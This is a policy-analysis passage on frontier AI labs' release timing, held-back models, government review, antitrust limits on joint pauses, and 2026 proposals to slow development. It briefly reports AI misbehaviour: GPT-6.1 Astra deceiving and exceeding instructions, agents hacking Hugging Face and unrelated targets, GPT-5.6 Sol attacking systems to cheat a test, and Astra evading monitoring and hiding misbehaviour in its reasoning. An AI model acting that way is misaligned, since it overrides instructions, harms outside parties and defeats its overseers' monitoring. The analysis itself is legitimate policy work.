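The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. A similar question arose in November 2026, when early reviewers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped tasks too soon. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI believed some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If a model changes enough in the last days before release to alter a reviewer's verdict, earlier safety results may also be out of date.

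### Launches within days of each other

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. That November xAI's Grok 4.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on consecutive days. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

Autumn 2026 was busier still. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the same week that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models (Axios, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described OpenAI's pace that month as "breakneck". Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026) and opened it to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*,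 2026).

Three more launches followed within nine days in November. Anthropic announced its new models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on the 9th. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

A dash in the table marks a gap in the evidence.

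| Model | Release | Nearest major launch by a rival | Known testing time | Source for testing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot | 7 February 2023, to a limited group | 1 day after Google announced Bard | — | — |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Same day as the first Claude | About 6 months | City AM |
| Bard | 21 March 2023 | 7 days after GPT-4 | 43 days with outside testers; time inside Google unknown | Google's announcements |
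| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 1 day before Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1 week for catastrophic dangers; about 2 months by outside experts | Washington Post; OpenAI's system card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 3 days before GPT-4.5 | Almost a week of extra tests; total unknown | Bloomberg Businessweek |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 1 day before Gemini 2.5 Flash | Less than a week for some testers | Financial Times |
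| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Same day as each other | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same week as updates from Anthropic, Meta and Google | "Several weeks" of added safety work; total unknown | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 to partners, 13 October to all | About a week after GPT-6 Sol and Luna | "Recent weeks" of use by Google staff, then 13 days with partners | Mills |
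| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 1 day before Gemini 4 Carbon | — | — |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 1 day after Claude Fable 5.2 | — | — |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 7 days after Gemini 4 Carbon | — | — |

Launches this frequent would often fall close together by chance. If a developer's rivals together launch 48 models a year at random times, there is about a 33% chance that at least one of those launches comes within a day of the developer's own, and an 86% chance that at least one comes within a week. With 24 rival launches a year, the chances are still 18% and 63%. The higher rate is realistic, since OpenAI alone made five launches in the eleven weeks from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2. A gap of a week is therefore almost no evidence of a race. Several launches on the same day are stronger evidence, though companies also favour working days and avoid holidays, which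 makes shared dates more likely even without a race.

Even a deliberately timed launch does not necessarily involve less testing, because a company might finish a model, test it fully and hold it until a competitor makes an announcement.

Reports that a company moved a release date are better evidence of competitive pressure. In December 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought forward GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, after Altman declared an internal "code red". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, replied that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not why it came out that week. Both accounts could be true, because a company can work on a model for many months and still release it two weeks earlier than planned.

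Prices also suggest that the companies watch each other closely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. This evidence does not show whether either company reduced its testing.

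### Models that developers held back

| Model | What the developer held back | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | The whole release | Almost a week | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | Nine weeks, until a successor went on sale | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All access, after launch | 18 days | US government |
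| GPT-5.6, 2026 | General release, at first | — | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Parts of training and the release | Several weeks | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The whole release | Permanently | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | General release | 13 days | Google, while taking part in a voluntary government review |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, from November 2026 | General release | Until filters against misuse improve | Anthropic |

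There is no public sign that any of these decisions depended on an understanding with a rival.

Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Axios reported that the model could find and exploit security flaws that people had overlooked in widely used software for nearly two decades. Without being ordered to, Anthropic gave about 150 organisations access to the model (TechSpot, *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, 2026) so that defenders could repair their software first.

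A developer loses less by restricting a release than by delaying it, because it can still gain customers, publicity and useful feedback. The restriction also didn't last long. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model, Mythos 5 for a small group and Fable 5 for everyone. In Fable 5, safeguards passed requests on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly", so it made these safeguards cautious, although they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. In effect, the company made its product slightly less useful instead of waiting for more precise filters.

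The best documented release delay is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it intended to release. On 6 August its staff concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It kept a large training run for later versions of Astra on hold until 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

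OpenAI's decision to slow the release of its Astra model may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was following its Preparedness Framework, and a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

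The extra weeks helped OpenAI improve Astra's safety, although some of the improvement came from longer-running work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests in a test of attempts to bypass safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that gave the models a chance to cheat by attacking surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra never did.

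OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra before it had solved every problem it knew about. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. Six days after the launch, the company revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, and to add that finding no failures does not prove a model reliable. A slower launch might have left time to include these points from the start.

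Three weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar reported that the model was supposed to be a major improvement at working without human help.

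OpenAI's decision to cancel its best upgrade just as a rival was catching up is the hardest case to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom. Two days later, Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon and claimed that it beat GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. The sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the cancellation. Customers also have little use for an agent that deceives them, so commercial caution and concern for the public both favored canceling it.

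Google's delay is weaker evidence of restraint. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised a major model for June that never appeared, and Mills reports that poor morale at Google DeepMind was part of the reason. By September Google had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. It still limited Argon to cybersecurity defenders for 13 days while it tested further.

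On 30 November, in the essay that revealed Anthropic's training delay, Amodei also announced an open-ended pause on the general release of new frontier models, which will last until the company's filters against misuse improve. Fable 5.2, which was three weeks old, stayed on sale. The pause will become expensive only if Anthropic has a finished model that it can't sell while competitors are selling theirs. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

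Developers seem to have copied one another's staged releases. Soon after Mythos Preview, OpenAI prepared to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber only to "trusted" users. Hart compared this directly to Anthropic's approach in *OpenAI’s new security model is for ‘critical cyber defenders’ only*. OpenAI then limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and Google released Argon to defenders first. The companies could have done this without an agreement, since each had a model that could help attackers and Anthropic had shown that a limited release was commercially tolerable. However, OpenAI's September statement that it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks suggests direct cooperation. Such a system would let companies compare the strength of their safeguards before a release.

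### The government as gatekeeper

The disclosure of Mythos Preview pushed the Trump administration into what Axios called "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". The administration used this power most forcefully on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model, and the company turned both off late that evening (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, but the shutdown cut off all customers, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality.

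Two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. On 30 June it lifted the controls completely. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. He also said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

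The government's other interventions were softer. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports one analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice. That description is fair, because the administration can shut down a product with a letter and so doesn't need to make its requests compulsory.

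Government review could in principle remove the competitive disadvantage of delaying a release if the same officials reviewed every developer's model for the same 30 days. In August, however, Axios reported that companies briefed on the framework still did not know how long a review would take or who would see their models. The June order had the opposite effect because it took one developer's models off the market for 18 days while its competitors could keep selling theirs.

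## Whether antitrust law prevents safety agreements

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held back models independently or at the government's request. If two of them had agreed to hold back models, they might have broken antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) analyzes how this rule applies to AI developers.

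### How courts judge agreements between competitors

A court first asks whether the companies agreed at all. If Anthropic delays a model and Google then decides to delay its own, neither has broken Section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if each was watching the other.

If a court finds that competitors made an agreement, it usually judges the agreement by one of two standards. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are normally illegal in themselves ("per se"), and the court won't consider their benefits. It judges most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake half as much bread, they have broken the law whatever their motive. If they share a laboratory that tests flour for mould, the rule of reason applies and they will probably win.

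The Department of Justice (DOJ) can bring civil and criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, even if the federal agencies have no objection, and a company that loses to a private plaintiff generally pays three times the damage.

Safety may not count as a benefit even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) doubts that courts would accept that competition in AI is too dangerous, though they might be more lenient because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people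 who had bought nothing from the companies.

### Where safety cooperation falls

| Form of cooperation | Likely standard | Legal risk | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Rule of reason | Low | Including prices, launch dates or product plans |
| Common tests and standards | Rule of reason | Low | Using the standard to keep newcomers out |
| Joint delay of a release | Possibly illegal per se | High | A direct contract between rivals |
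| Joint cap on training | Possibly illegal per se | High | No end date, or no specific danger behind it |

The first two forms can still reduce competition. A developer that tests a rival's unreleased model may be able to guess when the model will launch, and could then relax its own schedule.

A joint delay carries more risk because customers go without a product they would have had under competition. *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett, describes four ways to organise such a delay, and Felstead assesses each.

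1. Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This is safe legally, since nobody has agreed to anything.
2. Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a danger test. A court could well find this illegal per se.
3. Each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure still stops another company's work.
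4. A law requires the pause. Obeying a law is not a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem disappears.

Developers might defend the third design by comparing it to the rules of a sport, but the comparison is strained. Courts accept that football teams must agree on rules because otherwise there would be no matches to sell, whereas AI developers can sell models without pausing together.

A cap on training would probably face the same objection as a delay, since it limits what companies can develop. It may be even harder to defend, because a delayed model eventually reaches customers, while a cap could mean that nobody ever builds it. OpenAI's Charter could also raise an antitrust problem. OpenAI can decide alone to stop competing with a rival, but the Charter also promises to start assisting that rival, which would require the rival's consent and therefore an agreement between the two.

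Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work (commitments, notifications, verification and consequences for cheating) also prove that an agreement exists. The repeated-game models lead to the same difficulty, since a safety pact needs much the same mechanisms as a cartel.

### What existing tools could do

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Developers could probably use the act to design tests together. But the act protects only work under a contract and excludes agreements that restrict output, so it helps least with an agreement to pause. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, are temporary and can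 be reviewed.

The DOJ and FTC could also publish guidance. In December 2024, they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. By July 2026 they were preparing new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Having few developers can be a legal handicap, as the old guidelines show. They presumed a research collaboration lawful if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. If only the five leading developers count, a collaboration could have included at most two of them and still qualified for this presumption. A safety pact works best when it includes every frontier developer, but customers then have no alternative.

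Developers with a particular plan can ask the DOJ for a business review letter. The DOJ may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. A favourable answer describes only the DOJ's present intention. Felstead found no legal barrier to asking, but wrote in November 2025 that no frontier developer had done so, perhaps because developers feared that a refusal to answer would leave them worse off. These reviews often take months, which is too slow for a newly discovered jailbreak but not for a pact that companies expect to last for years. Neither guidance nor a letter would stop a private lawsuit.

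Felstead also mentions Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement for national defence, but only if the president has approved the agreement.

### The bill in Congress

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about listed dangers, including weapons, loss of control and theft by foreign adversaries. It would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the training or release of AI because of those dangers, if the companies first notified the DOJ, though they would not have to wait for its approval.

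An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), covered only exchanging information or assistance to coordinate such delays, while the Senate bill covers the agreements themselves.

The protection has limits. A company that was sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct served another purpose. This could be hard for a cap on training, because the cap would also save each company a lot of money in computing costs. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a pact that was likely to increase the listed dangers overall. Since those dangers include some AI development by China, a court might have to decide whether a pause would let Chinese developers catch up.

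The bill's fate is unclear, but it does not appear to have become law by early December. In September a person familiar with the matter said it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which said any AI proposal was unlikely to pass before the end of the year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) also reported that senators had secured an exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year.

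### European law

Developers that sell in Europe also have to satisfy EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". An agreement can escape the ban if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it must and does not eliminate competition. A pact between all the leading developers would struggle to meet the last condition. A separate regulation treats joint research more leniently, and Felstead cites it as a possible route for safety work. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI developers that adopted a common safety standard and promised not to exceed it would run a similar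 risk.

### The waiver dispute and the lawsuit

In his September 2026 essay calling for slower development, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety, and cited airlines as a precedent.

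Both companies could be right if they meant different kinds of conversation. Airlines can share lessons from accidents without agreeing to fly less, and developers can probably discuss tests in the same way. But if they discuss how fast to train their next models, a plaintiff could use the conversation as evidence of an illegal agreement.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on the day Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They trace the coordination back to the July letter from AI company employees (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI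 and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to what they call replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

No court appears to have ruled on the claim by early December. The subscribers' best evidence is those public endorsements, which are not commitments. The subscribers will also find it hard to show what they lost. Three of the four defendants released new flagship models in November.

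### What antitrust experts said

For *AI & Antitrust*, published on 17 November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new AI capabilities. The most common view was that such agreements need no exemption but that guidance would help. Several experts thought existing law was enough, and almost nobody wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

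The answers are anonymous and come from people the Chamber chose, so they show a range of opinion but shouldn't be read as a poll. Respondents also disagreed on the central legal question. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, while another thought the *Professional Engineers* ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against harm to competition at all.

### A real deterrent or a convenient excuse

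The best evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation concerns distillation (copying a model by training on its answers). Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony and adds that employees of leading developers often blame cautious company lawyers. Both sources favour changing the law. Meserole was asking Congress for clearer rules, and advisers on the Schiff–Banks bill wrote the article. Still, the companies have little reason to use antitrust law as an excuse here, because they would profit from fighting distillation together.

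Doubt about antitrust law had a milder effect in cybersecurity, where it limited the sharing of warnings but didn't prevent it. Industries had been sharing warnings through their own centers since the late 1990s. In 2014 the DOJ and FTC found that some companies still hesitated to share them because of legal advice, and told them that antitrust law was no obstacle. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption in December 2015.

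Others distrust the developers' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both safety regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But a company could consistently make both requests, since it might want permission to cooperate until a law passes. The Trump administration dismissed the exemption bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Trump also opposed the slowdown itself, so his officials had another reason to refuse the exemption.

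Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the waiver debate suggests. They have not used all of it. When OpenAI and Anthropic failed to agree on a second round of cross-tests, the suggested obstacles were copying and liability for known dangers, not antitrust. Antitrust law also does not stop a company from keeping its own promise to pause, yet four developers weakened or dropped theirs.

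Antitrust law therefore explains some of the caution about sharing information, but little of the shortage of common tests and firm individual commitments. A joint pause would carry serious legal risk, but that risk may not be what has prevented one, because no two developers are known to have negotiated terms for lawyers to reject. In the race models, competition gives developers enough reason not to agree to a pause even if the law allowed it.

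Google endorsed the Schiff–Banks bill in a statement released by Senator Banks's office (2026). Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI also supported it, telling Senator Schiff's office (2026) that companies with legal protection "lose the excuse for staying silent". The bill would keep companies' notices to the DOJ confidential, so outsiders might still struggle to tell whether companies had used that protection for a joint delay.

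## Attempts in 2026 to agree on slower development

Between June and December 2026, several developers publicly proposed slowing down together, but no two are known to have negotiated a joint pause.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development worldwide. Quartz (2026) attributes the paper to Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.

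Anthropic had not reached that point, but Clark and Favaro published internal figures on how much of the work AI was already doing. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In a standard exercise, Claude has to speed up a small model's training code. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Anthropic's models achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026.

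Claude was weaker at deciding what to research. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful path, and asked Claude what to do next in each case. Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favors Claude because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

Clark and Favaro did not want Anthropic to pause alone. *What's Happening Now* quotes them as writing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation they wanted. Heise online's *Skynet scenario* reported that they also feared less cautious developers would use a pause to catch up. They therefore made a conditional offer, quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. They expected that Anthropic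 "would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other developers at or near the frontier did the same and there were systems to verify it.

Anthropic said only that it "expected" to slow down if its rivals did too. No rival made a matching pledge, and the systems needed to verify one did not exist. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* found the plan short on specifics. Anthropic loosely modeled the plan on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union verified by inspecting each other's sites. Training runs are harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count, because a training run looks much like any other work in a data center.

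Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the timing invited suspicion because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### The Hugging Face breach and the employees' letter

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. The agents had attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei said that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he took the incident very seriously. He thought a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for instructions could have done catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Other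 companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but milder incidents, and he wanted every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened at its own company.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. By mid-September, the statement had 1,386 signatories.

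The breach probably did not prompt the letter. A week is a short time to collect more than a thousand signatures, and the letter is about AI that automates AI research, not hacking. But the breach did change how people received the letter. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people grew far more alarmed as more details of the breach came out.

The signatories asked for tools but did not specify what those tools would limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defined pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. This requires a way to measure capability and someone to check the measurement, and most of the argument that autumn was about those two requirements. One signatory commented that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that a bad version could make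 things worse.

### Amodei's three steps

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave the breach as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He argued that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm that they had, but he did not mean that training should stop.

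1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

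Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and asked governments to require it of other companies. The second step is mutual restraint, though Amodei gave no figure for the limit. He said parts of this step would need government support for legal reasons, which started the dispute over an antitrust waiver.

Amodei also said he had not supported earlier calls to pause because the models of 2023 could not deceive people or act independently to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

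Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed the essay by that evening. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as another supporter and notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had argued the other way two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to all of these companies, so slower development could reduce its sales without protecting it from any rival. Altman promised to bring in evaluators too. Those who replied supported the second step, the one that would have slowed development, but did not propose terms for it.

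Anthropic also proposed things to measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expected these numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down, so a rival could check them for evidence of restraint. The rival would still need someone inside the company to confirm that the numbers were accurate.

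### A regulator run by the industry

The same month, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects their books, and can fine or expel a firm. An AI authority with similar powers could set a common safety test, send examiners to check how each company ran it, and penalise any company that released a model that hadn't passed.

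FINRA can do this because federal law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so an expelled firm loses its business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked a ruling could leave the authority and keep selling models. The plan therefore depended on legislation as well as on the companies. By early December there was no public sign that the authority had begun work.

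Agreeing on what to limit was also difficult. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had explained to employees three proposals the industry was discussing. The newsletter predicted that OpenAI would discover how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The proposal for embedded evaluators made more progress than any other part of the September plan. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the evaluation nonprofit METR had started work. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

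| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees; SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Embedded, within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Each organisation publishes independently |
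| What the company can hold back | Some sensitive information | Confidential information; it can also ask for delays |

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describe the terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Anthropic has no veto over what the evaluators publish. This is important because a favorable report could not reassure a rival if the evaluators needed permission to publish an unfavorable one.

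On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

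Anthropic's reason is fair. A report explaining exactly how AI speeds up research would help rivals do the same, and could show them how close the race is, which is the information hazard that Armstrong and colleagues described. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down now has to rely on METR's account of what it saw. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR itself was unsure which was right.

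METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two companies ever agreed to limit something, METR could check whether both complied without revealing either company's secrets to the other. Neither company has given METR that job.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, which proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. The fifth principle, pacing, would let the government block training or a release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

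Anthropic had also taken two steps on its own. It had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym reposted, Amodei explained that the company did not yet meet the higher standard of security and alignment it had set for the next generation. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using any model that advanced the frontier for research on making future models more capable.

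Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, perhaps slightly more (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The estimate comes from the group's takeoff model, a simulation in which AI speeds up AI research, which leads to better AI sooner. The forecasters compare when a given capability arrives with and without a restriction, under a wide range of assumptions, and report the median difference. The training delay has little effect in this simulation because research continues throughout. If the new model would have made Anthropic's research 6% faster (an invented figure, for rough illustration), going without it for 42 days would lose about two and a half days of progress.

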